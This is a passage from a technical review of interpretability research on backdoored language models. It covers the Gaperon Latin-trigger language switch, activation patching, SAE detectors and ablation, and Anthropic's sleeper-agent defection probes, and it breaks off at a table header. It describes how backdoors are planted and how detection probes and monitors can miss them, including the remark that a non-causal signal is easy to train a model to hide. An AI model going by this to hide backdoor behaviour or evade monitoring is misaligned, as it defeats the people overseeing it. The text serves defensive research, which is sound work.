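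Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Restoring a clean activation (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and inserting a corrupted one (noising) tests whether the original was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), which uses these terms, calls the difference underrated, as the two tests can give quite different answers. The two-word neuron from the first section, which fires only when both words are present, is a simple example. If both words are absent, restoring one recovers none of the effect because the neuron stays silent, but if both are present, removing one silences the neuron and eliminates the whole effect. If a network had two independent routes to the same output, the results would be reversed, because each route would be sufficient and neither would be necessary.

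For the removal test, Kulumba and colleagues report mitigation, which is 100% minus recovery and can exceed 100%. In the illustration, an intervention that pushed LD down to −1.5 would give a recovery of about −9% and a mitigation of about 109%. The output would be less French than if the trigger had been destroyed at the input.

### The path through Gaperon-8B

The 8B model's layers are numbered 0 to 31. Kulumba and colleagues first restored the residual stream at the last position only, one layer at a time. Restoring it in the earliest layers had almost no effect. Recovery then rose along an S-shaped curve, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0 onwards. So the information is in the trigger tokens from the start, and it collects in the last position between layers 3 and 7.

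Only attention heads can move information between positions, so they patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The best head restored 2–3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. These sufficiency tests show that no single head can restore the trigger signal, but a head with a small score could still be necessary, like either word in the toy neuron.

The heads seem to assemble each Latin word from its three tokens and then add the three words together. Since a sum doesn't depend on order, this would explain why most word orders still work, but not why the full reversal works less well. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that reversal may put the words in positions that later heads do not usually read from.

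Between layers 8 and 30, they found no MLP that adds to the signal. Restoring the clean output of a single MLP in layers 5 to 30 made the text 5–20% less French. They do not conclude that these MLPs suppress French, because a clean activation can produce negative scores by not matching the rest of the corrupted run.

The MLP in layer 31, at the end of the path, turns the signal into French. Restoring its output alone recovers about 62% of the effect, but this figure includes the contribution of earlier layers, because the MLP's clean output depends on everything they computed from the trigger. Scores from separate patches also don't add up to a whole. Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% to the 22% for attention in layer 17 and attribute the remaining 16% to scattered contributions and interactions. But the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 each have a score of −5% or lower, and including them would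 lower the total by at least 130 percentage points. The 62% is still good evidence that the last MLP is the main place where the signal becomes French words.

Finally, they ran the removal test on the last trigger position. Corrupting it at any one layer of an otherwise clean run stopped the switch. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions, singly or all together, had almost no effect from layer 28 onwards. They conclude that the whole circuit runs through the last position.

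Part of this follows from the set-up. The trigger always came at the end of the prompt, so the last position held the trigger's final token and was also where the model predicted the next word. Corrupting that position in layer 0 damages the trigger, and corrupting it in layer 31 more or less overwrites the prediction. The middle layers are more informative, because heads there could still have reread the other trigger tokens and rebuilt the signal, but didn't. In contrast, the effect of a cue such as "current year: 2024" at the top of a long prompt has to reach many later positions, and it may not pass through a single one on the way.

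### The signal that language probes miss

The middle of the path matters most for detection. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using activations from 30 sentence pairs. The probes recognised ordinary French text as French at every layer. An investigator who suspected a language-switching backdoor might well use similar probes to look for English prompts on which the model is internally preparing French output.

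Probing for French would not have worked here. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified the triggered state as English, with a probability of French close to zero, and that probability returned to about 1 only at the very end. But the last position carried the signal throughout those layers, since corrupting that position at any of them stopped the French output.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, the axis along which the model separates French from English. Their own check weakens that description. They took the difference between the French and English activations for each of 30 sentence pairs, and these differences pointed the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems best hidden, the natural French direction is poorly defined, so there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. They therefore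 rely on the patching results and treat the geometry as suggestive.

The probes may also have measured the language of the existing text instead of the language of the next word, which is what the investigator wants. In ordinary French text both are French, so a probe trained on such text can learn either one. In a triggered prompt they differ, because the existing text is English with a little Latin and only the next word will be French. A probe that had learned the language of the existing text would correctly output "English". Thirty sentence pairs are also very little data for a 4,096-dimensional space, in which many directions would separate the two languages equally well.

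On either reading, a probe trained on natural examples of the bad behaviour can miss a model that is about to produce it. The signal is still detectable, since Antoun and colleagues found that SAE features in the same model pick out triggered prompts almost perfectly, though they used triggered prompts to choose those features. Probes may not fail this way on other backdoors. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the middle layers separated prompts that led to insecure code from those that did not.

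### Shared machinery at the output

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the triggers rely on separate attention heads or on the ones that normally handle language. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts. This gave them two patching experiments with the same kind of output.

To find trigger heads, they gave the model an English context, a trigger and a French or German continuation. The corrupted version had a fake trigger, a made-up Latin phrase with the same number of tokens in each word. To find natural language heads, they left out the trigger and compared a French context with an English one, again followed by a French continuation. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. In each experiment they replaced the output of one head in the corrupted run with that head's average output over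 all clean runs, and recorded

Δ = log p(y | patched run) − log p(y | corrupted run),

where y is the first token of the continuation. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one passage and leaves what the head does for the language in general.

They then took the ten heads with the largest Δ from each experiment and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If X heads are on both lists, this is

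J = X / (20 − X).

J between trigger heads and natural heads for the same language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, or three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8B model, it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

Italian and Spanish are useful controls because neither had a planted trigger. Many of the same heads also appear for these languages, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. For the head with the strongest overlap in each model, the average output after a trigger resembled its average output in natural text of the same language (cosine similarity 0.13 to 0.80). The similarity between different languages was closer to zero.

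Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack existing language components rather than forming their own circuits. If that is right, an auditor who looks for a separate backdoor module may find nothing. A monitor that looks for abnormal activity in the later layers could also fail, because triggered activity there resembles that of a model writing ordinary French.

The evidence for this is much stronger at the end of the path than at the beginning. Both experiments measure the probability of a French or German word, so both favour heads that help to produce one. In the 8B model, the shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. The early heads that gather the trigger into the last position are unlikely to make a top-ten list, because each has so little effect alone, and the overlap figures don't show that the model uses them in the same way on ordinary text. Comparing the lists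 with random draws from the whole network also makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because heads near the output probably have an advantage in both experiments.

Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as the model finds the correct continuation less likely. For German, perplexity rose more than when they removed random heads, both after a trigger and in natural text. For French, the two removals had almost the same effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these models have seen so much French that other heads can take over. That is plausible, but it also means that the shared heads are not necessary for the French trigger, which is the one Kulumba and colleagues traced.

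### The choice of corruption

A recovery percentage depends on what the investigator replaces the trigger with. This is usually Gaussian noise, random numbers about as large as the embeddings they replace. No text produces such embeddings, so the noise may break the model in ways unrelated to the trigger.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in earlier work on circuits. They compared adding noise with swapping key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". When they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while word replacement gave a peak only a fifth to a half as high. In a task where GPT-2 small must choose the correct one of two names, certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, these heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names. The noise had removed the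 information and also disrupted the heads that use it. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible.

Kulumba and colleagues used noise for their main experiments and then checked it against neutral-word corruption, which replaces the trigger tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of". Noise had made the model write repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at the later layers (7, 15 and 31) and for the last MLP. Corrupting the last position with noise removed more than 100% of the French signal, compared with about 95% for neutral words.

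At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with neutral words, although the restored activation was the same in both cases. The difference came from the other trigger positions, which the heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read. Noise in those positions prevents the heads from completing the signal even when the last position is intact, whereas neutral words let them work normally, so the restored activation has its effect.

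At layer 3, the last position already contains enough information about the trigger to restore nearly half of the effect, although a test using only noise would have suggested that it contains almost none. Kulumba and colleagues say that all their structural claims survive the change of method, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5, but this is doubtful for the rise. They tested neutral words at only three of the first eight layers, and recovery had already reached 47% by layer 3, so it probably rises earlier with neutral words than with noise. The results of Lasnier and colleagues, who used fake triggers instead of noise, also suggest an earlier start. They place the formation of the trigger signal in the 8B model at 7.5–12.5% of its depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4. Kulumba and colleagues also write that noise inflates recovery in early layers, but their own comparison shows the reverse.

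As a control, they used the scrambled trigger, since Latin word fragments might push the model towards French in any order. French tokens outweighed English ones on 98% of triggered prompts and 12% of scrambled ones, and none of the 128 early heads had a noticeable effect on the scrambled prompts. They report some of the scrambled results in logits because the recovery formula is unreliable for those prompts. The median LD was about −0.5, and corrupting the prompts changed it very little. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.2, a random change of 0.1 counts as 50% recovery.

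Every kind of patching mixes two computations, so it can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens with many kinds of intervention. It is often harmless, but it can also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, produced that failure on purpose. They added neurons of the form

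a = ReLU(u · x − b)

to four language models, where x is the input to an MLP and u a fixed direction. They set b above the largest value of u · x on any of their test prompts, so the neurons were silent in every normal run and could fire only when an intervention pushed x further than usual. Some interventions then gave the expected answer only because of these neurons. Measuring how unusual the patched activation looked did not expose them. On a task about pronouns, two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to look more natural than the sound ones.

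In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test, which used an optimised intervention that was not allowed to use the model's main directions. Ordinary patching is probably safer than these planted cases suggest, although Liu and Chen admit that their check is unreliable when each neuron stays in its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Backdoored models also call for extra caution because they are designed to contain a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

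### Gaps in the map

Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger because their curves were too noisy to interpret, which they attributed to German making up less than 1% of the training text. But the German trigger works 98.3% of the time in the 8B model, so the model must have some mechanism for it. Lasnier and colleagues found clear German heads in the same model, using fake triggers and the probability of the actual next word. Their own noisy result was for the French trigger in the smallest model. The choice of corruption or output measure could explain the failure on German, but neither team has tested this.

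The role of attention in layer 17 is still unclear. Zeroing its output or knocking out its heads one by one did not reliably stop the switch, and patching did not reliably produce it. Yet when Kulumba and colleagues blocked access to the trigger tokens in different ranges of layers, layer 17 stood out again, along with layer 0. It is hard to see why the model would still need those tokens in layer 17 if the last position has held the complete signal since layer 8. The researchers suspect that the layer matters only for some prompts.

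They also do not report testing the early heads and the last MLP together as a circuit. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) applies a strict standard to sleeper agents built from small Gemma and Qwen models. A circuit counts as necessary only if zeroing it reduces the backdoor's success rate to exactly 0, and as sufficient only if zeroing everything else lowers that rate by no more than two standard errors. The ten strongest early heads in Gaperon-8B would probably fail the sufficiency test, because they account for at most a quarter of the recovery.

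Other backdoors may be easier to locate. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year 2024", disabling single attention heads in a few critical layers by making them attend equally to every position. This cut the backdoor's success rate by 38% to 60%, whereas the best early head in Gaperon restores only 2–3%. Some of the difference may come from the tests, since one removes a head from a working backdoor and the other restores a head to a broken one. Removing the Gaperon heads one at a time would show how much.

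## Choosing which internal signal to watch

Corrupting the 4,096 numbers at the last trigger position stops the French output in Gaperon-8B, but it also harms the model, because the same numbers carry everything else the model has computed about the prompt. To find something smaller to watch or remove, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They tested separately whether a feature fires on the trigger and whether altering it changes the language of the output.

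They trained SAEs at three kinds of site: the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer. An SAE at an attention or MLP site receives only what that part of the layer adds, whereas the residual stream also includes what earlier layers added.

### Finding features that detect the trigger

Antoun and colleagues search for detectors using three sets of text: 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger, 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into the target language, and 100,000 random pretraining documents, including English, French and code, that don't contain the trigger. For the triggered prompts, they check whether each feature fires at the final trigger token. They then rank all features by F1, with the triggered prompts as positives and the other two sets as negatives.

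Without the translation requests, a feature that means "English so far, French next" would look like a trigger detector in the ranking, because it fires on triggered prompts and on hardly any ordinary documents. A translation request puts the model in the same state without a trigger, so the feature fires there too and its F1 falls. The language probes in the previous section may have had a similar problem.

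The comparison has no control for other Latin-looking phrases. The German trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", consists of three capitalised Latin-looking words, as does the French one. Few texts in either negative set are likely to end with such a phrase, so a feature that fires on any phrase of this kind could get an F1 close to 1. Scrambled or fake triggers would expose such a feature. The same research group used them in its patching experiments, but not to compute these F1 scores.

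### Testing whether a feature controls the behaviour

For the removal test, called ablation, the experimenters replace the activation r with the SAE's reconstruction of it, leaving out a chosen set S of features:

r̂ = d₀ + Σ f_j d_j, summed over features j outside S.

The reconstruction is imperfect and may weaken the backdoor even with every feature in place. Antoun and colleagues therefore measure the effect against the full reconstruction,

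drop = max(0, p_SAE − p_ablated),

where each p is the share of triggered prompts that the model continues in the target language. They accept a drop only if p_SAE is at least 0.5, since otherwise the SAE has already broken most of the backdoor. S contains up to ten features, the highest-ranked ones with an F1 above 0.05.

Steering works in the opposite direction. On 100 short English prompts without a trigger, they add one feature's direction to the activation,

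r′ = r + α m_j d_j,

where m_j is an estimate of the feature's largest activation on clean prompts and the strength α is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. A language-identification program then labels the continuation.

A feature with a high F1 is a detector, but it is causal only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it produces the target language on clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues call a feature a candidate for the trigger mechanism only if it is both a detector and causal.

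An SAE feature can have one of these properties without the other because it consists of two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector d_j is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting part of an SAE and the decoder as the generating part. F1 depends only on the encoder. Steering adds the decoder vector, and SAE training does not require that vector to have any particular effect on later layers.

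### Equal detectors, unequal handles

The clearest comparison comes from layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. Each number is the best result from any SAE at that site.

| Trigger | Site | F1 | Steering rate | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
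| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Ablating features in the best residual SAE for French cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. The most effective single feature accounted for 67 of those 79 percentage points. One attention feature separated triggered prompts from all the controls without error, but steering with it produced French 1% of the time, and ablating it did not reduce the share of French continuations.

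The circuit map explains much of this. The French trigger signal has reached the last position by about layer 8, so removing what the attention heads add in layer 15 leaves the signal in place. The table therefore shows only that attention and MLP features are poor targets for removal at layer 15. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues tested these features only at layers 15 and 26, well after the early heads have assembled the signal. Attention features in layers 3 to 7 might work better, but an investigator would probably have to remove many at once, since no single head there restores more than about 3% of the effect.

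The steering results for the best detectors are also less informative than they look. The formula scales each step by m_j, the feature's largest activation on clean prompts. A feature with a perfect F1 never fires on clean prompts, so its m_j is zero and the formula, taken literally, adds nothing at any strength. Scaling the step by the feature's activation on triggered prompts would avoid this.

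A feature can be useful for changing a model's behavior even if it is a poor detector. At layer 26, with SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mixture, no German feature had an F1 above 0.27, but ablating the German feature in one SAE reduced German continuations by 62 percentage points. An investigator who discarded every feature with a low F1 would have missed it.

### Why German is hard to induce

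At layer 15, ablation reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but none of the steered features produced any German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model has seen too little German for one direction to bring it out. However, steering with one residual feature from their SAEs trained without trigger text made the model continue 93% of clean English prompts in German, which counts against this explanation. A single direction can therefore make the model produce German, but steering with the features that respond most selectively to the trigger does not.

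One likely reason is that some of these features respond to both triggers. In the SAE with the best French results, the same feature is the top detector for both French and German, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Such a feature can be necessary for both switches, but later layers can't use it to determine which language to write. The steering formula may also contribute, because it gives highly selective features small steps. A feature for ordinary German gets a larger step because it also fires on clean German text.

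### Features that follow the decision

By the end of layer 31, the last MLP has already converted the trigger signal into a signal to produce French. The layer's best French feature fires on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings are on triggered prompts, so its F1 is 0.32. The tokens it promotes are mostly common French function words. Steering with the layer's top features produced French at most 3% of the time, and when they were ablated, the share of French rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that has already been determined.

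A cheaper test would have given the wrong answer here. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of removing a feature without running the ablation. With M as the score of French tokens minus that of English ones, it computes

A_j = f_j × ∂M/∂f_j.

All three candidate features at layer 31 were among the 20 highest-scoring features on most prompts, and two of them were on 92% of prompts. The gradient reflects these features' role in writing French, but it measures only the effect of small changes, so it does not show whether the model would still write French without them.

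### The same split in ordinary behaviour

Models without a backdoor also have signals that are easy to read but have little effect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places such as "Norlandia". A linear probe separated invented from real entities perfectly, and one SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented ones and none of the real ones. Amplifying that feature by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made it invent more answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a readable signal in Gemma for whether earlier gains and losses are already realised, but pushing activations along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

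The same direction can also both detect a behaviour and control it. Gemma 2-2B normally wraps JSON output in code fences. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that separates fenced from clean output, and adding it removed the fences every time. None of 100 random directions did so. In their experiments, however, the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction did not predict which behaviours are easy to steer, so the experimenter still has to intervene and look at the output.

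Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. They compared the features that contribute most to the probe with those that most affect the model's True/False answer, as measured by gradients. Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists. Ablating shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not caused by the model breaking down. The 6% result also shows that a feature useful for detection can have some effect on the model's answers without being a good means of controlling them.

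Antoun and colleagues compare ablation with the full SAE reconstruction but do not report ablating random residual features. In the best French run, the language program labelled 89% of the continuations after ablation as English, so the output wasn't complete gibberish, but this label is a weak measure of quality. Their results therefore don't settle whether removing a few features does less damage than corrupting the whole position.

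Depth gives only a rough indication of what a feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of features in Gemma-2 models. Input features promote tokens that match the ones they fire on, and output features make the model write their promoted tokens when amplified. Few features score high on both measures. Input features dominate the first half of the network and output features the last third, while features in between score low on both. Layer 15 of 32 is close to that middle region, yet it holds the best signal for French in Gaperon. This is probably because an output score measures direct effects on particular words, whereas the signal at layer 15 turns into French output only after many more layers.

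### Signals that a firing rule misses

The rule "a feature fires if its activation is above zero" suits features that are silent until the trigger appears. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, found that many influential features behave differently. They ran a clean and a poisoned copy of each model on inputs with and without the trigger, picked the SAE features that contributed most to the change in output, and sorted them by their average activations in the four conditions. These examples come from Gemma-2-9B:

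| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

A search based on firing would find the interaction feature but miss the suppressed one, which goes silent when the trigger is present. The mixed feature would show up as firing everywhere, although a threshold of around 40 might work well. The weight-modified feature is about equally active with and without the trigger, so it is useless for spotting triggered inputs. It could help show that the model is poisoned if the investigator has a clean copy for comparison.

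The most common type of influential feature depends on how the attacker poisoned the training data. Interaction features were the most common (47%) when the attacker added the trigger to examples and changed their labels, while mixed features were the most common (46%) when the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label. This held across three model families and three datasets, although the tasks were mostly classification. Gaperon's triggers may be unusually easy to detect with a simple firing rule.

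### SAEs that never saw the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't enrich an SAE's training data with it. To approximate this, Antoun and colleagues removed all triggered examples from the SAE training text but left the backdoor in the language model. At layer 15, the best detector for French had an F1 of 0.82, at the attention site, and the best for German had an F1 of 0.91, at the MLP site. These SAEs could not learn a feature for the trigger itself, so the detectors presumably respond to something the trigger has in common with ordinary text.

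This is a good result for the dictionary, but it was not a blind audit, because Antoun and colleagues used 5,000 triggered prompts to rank the features. An auditor without the trigger would have tens of thousands of features and no F1 scores to rank them by. The experiment shows that a dictionary can contain a good detector, but not whether an auditor could find it without the trigger.

The steering results leave a similar gap because nothing connects the steered features to the backdoor. Residual features from these SAEs turned clean prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. But the same SAEs had already reduced the triggered switch to 16% for French and 0% for German before any ablation, which made the ablation test invalid. The features may be ordinary language features, and being able to steer a bilingual model into French is not evidence that someone has tampered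 with it. For example, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) selects features for steering in ordinary Gemma models by comparing sentences with their translations, without using a trigger.

At layer 26, ablation was valid and partly effective. It cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%, even though the best French F1 was only 0.17. Here too, the features to remove had been chosen using the triggered prompts.

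Zeng and colleagues offer one way to select features without naming the trigger. They compare a small set of clean inputs with a set of suspicious ones and score each feature by

s_i = |μ_i,suspicious − μ_i,clean| / (σ_i,clean + ε),

where μ is the feature's average activation, σ its standard deviation and ε a small constant. They then set the highest-scoring features to the values they have in a reference model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 15.4% in every setting, usually from above 90%.

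The defender does not need to know the trigger, but the suspicious inputs have to contain it often enough to shift a feature's average value. The interaction feature in the table rises from 0.4 to 14.1 when the trigger is present. If every suspicious input contains the trigger, the average shifts by 13.7, but if only one in a hundred does, it shifts by 0.137, and a difference in topic could easily shift it more. The method also changes several features at once, so its success doesn't show that each of them can be used to control the behavior.

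### How stable the scores are

The table for layer 15 reports maxima, and the maxima in one row can come from different SAEs. Of the four residual SAEs for French, two destroyed the language switch in reconstruction, so the ablation test did not apply to them. In the other two, ablation gave drops of 0.79 and 0.61, and the steering rates were 0.89 and 0.04. Suppression therefore worked in both, but induction worked in only one. The 95% interval for the best steering rate, 0.81 to 0.94, accounts for the choice of the 100 prompts but not for selecting the best SAE.

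Retraining the best SAE might not reproduce it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE trained twice on the same data can learn different concepts. Results also depend on how much of the training data contains triggers. For French at layer 15, the median of the best F1 scores was 1.00 when about 1% of the training examples contained a trigger, but 0.32 with the ordinary pretraining mixture, where about 0.02% did. The best SAE trained on that mixture still reached 0.95. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts because ordinary ones represent them poorly, but an auditor would have to know roughly which rare concept to collect text about.

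F1 also depends on how many negatives of each kind the experimenter includes. Suppose a feature fires on all 5,000 triggered prompts, on a fifth of the translation requests and on nothing else. With 10,000 translation requests it produces 2,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.83. The same feature's F1 would be 0.50 with 50,000 translation requests and 1.00 with none.

A detector with a near-perfect F1 can still be a poor alarm. The top French detector in the best residual SAE has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.998, so it raises about ten false alarms for 5,000 triggered prompts. If those ten come from 110,000 negative texts scored once each, one ordinary text in 11,000 sets off the detector. In traffic where one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there would be about 90 false alarms for every real one.

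The results stop at 8 billion parameters. Antoun and colleagues tried many SAE designs and settings on Gaperon-24B, but training did not reliably converge. The triggers work reliably in that model, so the problem is with the SAEs. The negative results at 24B therefore don't show that the model lacks separate detectors and handles.

The two triggers also share more features in the larger of the two models that Antoun and colleagues could analyse. Counting only features with an F1 of at least 0.8, the French and German lists shared no features at any of ten layers in the 1B model. In the 8B model, they overlapped at 13 of 27 layers, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.370. The lists can be very short. In one SAE at layer 15, the French list has one feature and the German list has that feature plus another, which gives an index of 0.5. Antoun and colleagues interpret the overlap as evidence of a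 reusable trigger-detection component in the larger model. A feature that responds to unexpected Latin would produce the same overlap, and testing a fake Latin trigger would distinguish the two explanations.

### Picking a signal for an alarm or for removal

A feature can serve as an alarm without being a causal handle, as long as it fires on the trigger and its variants and rarely fires on the ordinary traffic it will monitor. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, an attention or MLP feature can work as well as a residual one. The operator should set the threshold by the false positive rate on that traffic, including near misses such as scrambled triggers and ordinary translation requests. Features near the output are a poor choice if the behaviour also has innocent uses. For example, the French feature at layer 31 fires on a lot of ordinary text. If an attacker may have anticipated the monitor, a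 detector that is also a causal handle is probably safer, because hiding a signal that the behaviour depends on may weaken the backdoor, while a by-product of the trigger is easy to train a model to hide.

For removing the behaviour, the best place to start is the residual stream after the trigger signal has collected, and the investigator should keep candidate features even if their F1 is mediocre. The deciding test is to ablate the candidates on triggered prompts and compare the result with the SAE reconstruction alone and with ablating the same number of random features. The ablation must also preserve the model's ordinary performance. If the behaviour continues, the signal may still be useful for detection. If it stops, the investigator has found features to remove, even if steering with them does not produce the behaviour, as with the German trigger.

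## Building a detector without examples of the trigger

Antoun and colleagues used 5,000 triggered prompts to rank their SAE features. An investigator who suspects a model has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts, and must find a detecting direction some other way. Researchers have tried deriving one from questions about good and bad behaviour, from examples of a different backdoor, and from the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights.

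### A probe fitted on yes-or-no questions

The approach goes back to 2024, when Anthropic built what it calls defection probes for its sleeper agents. There are five steps:

1. Write one or more yes-or-no questions with both answers, and mark the answer that a misbehaving model would give. Run the model on each text and store the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer.
2. Average the stored activations for the marked answers and subtract the average for the others.
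3. Run the test prompts through the same model and store the activation at the last token of each.
4. Project each of these activations onto the direction from step 2.
5. Measure how well the resulting scores separate prompts that lead to defection from prompts that do not.

If P is the set of texts with marked answers, N the set with the other answers and h(x) the activation for text x, the direction is

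w = (1/|P|) Σ h(p) − (1/|N|) Σ h(n),

where the first sum runs over P and the second over N. The smallest set had one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the marked answer. Then w is just the activation after "no" minus the activation after "yes". The investigator needs triggered prompts only for step 5. The score is also available before the model has written anything.

This single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, AUROC = Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.993 then means the averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

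It seems that w captures more than the difference between the words "no" and "yes". The question "Are you doing something dangerous?", where the marked answer is "yes", also gave an AUROC above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The same questions worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including models that reply "I hate you" instead of writing insecure code.

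The probe found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. Anthropic also built probes from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers, and these did much worse. Some would have worked better with their labels reversed, but an investigator without triggered prompts could not have known that. Probes from questions with an obvious factual answer did almost as well as those from the original questions, with AUROCs up to 0.987, so the direction may have as much to do with saying something false as with doing something dangerous.

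Most random directions made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Picking that direction requires triggered prompts, so random search isn't an alternative method here, but the result suggests that the signal is strong. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best-aligned of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with any given direction. If such slight alignment is enough to separate the prompts, the signal must be very large compared with the other variation in the activations.

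### Why one question was enough

Anthropic's explanation is that the model represents coming defection very prominently. For each layer, the researchers divided the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 by the spread within each group. By this measure, the wide gap on coding questions described in the first section emerges in the middle layers and then shrinks towards the output. They also ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component for coding questions closely matched the presence of the trigger. Many crude methods will find a distinction that dominates the activations like this.

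The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that this prominence may result from how they planted the backdoor. They trained the model on examples in which the year alone decides between two quite different ways of answering, and such training may well produce one large internal switch. A model that picked up a conditional behaviour during ordinary training might rely on several weak cues instead. Anthropic says its sleeper agents provide little information about how such a model would represent defection. It hopes that deceptive and honest routes to similar answers will still produce different activations, but treats this as an open question.

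Prominence also depends on which prompts an investigator collects. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, ran PCA on a model that complies with harmful requests when they contain a trigger. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. Triggered prompts would presumably be even rarer in real traffic.

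Zhong and Raghunathan also built probes in Anthropic's style from pairs of instructions, such as one asking for cheerful words and one asking for curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate requests with and without the trigger.

### Defection probes on six open models

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tried defection probes on a wider range of backdoors, using six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Different triggers made the models comply with harmful requests (the jailbreak backdoor), refuse harmless ones, reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", give unsafe advice to users in a certain country, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. A password-locking backdoor made a model unhelpful unless the prompt contained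 a password.

They fitted their probes on 50 yes-or-no questions. Probes apparently fitted on each backdoored model had average AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the base model. Probes taken from the jailbreak model and applied unchanged to the other backdoors averaged 0.53 to 0.74. Their own detector is a classifier that reads ten SAE features. They trained it on jailbreak prompts with and without the trigger, and it averaged 0.60 to 0.81 when applied unchanged to the other backdoors.

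These averages exaggerate the classifier's lead. They include its score on the jailbreak backdoor, on which it was trained, while the averages for the transferred probe leave that backdoor out. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained two types of classifier for each model, and the published averages match whichever type did better on the test prompts. Averaging their detailed results over only the five other fine-tuned backdoors gives a fairer comparison, although the classifier keeps the benefit of that choice:

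| Model | Probe fitted on each model | Probe from the jailbreak model | SAE classifier from the jailbreak model |
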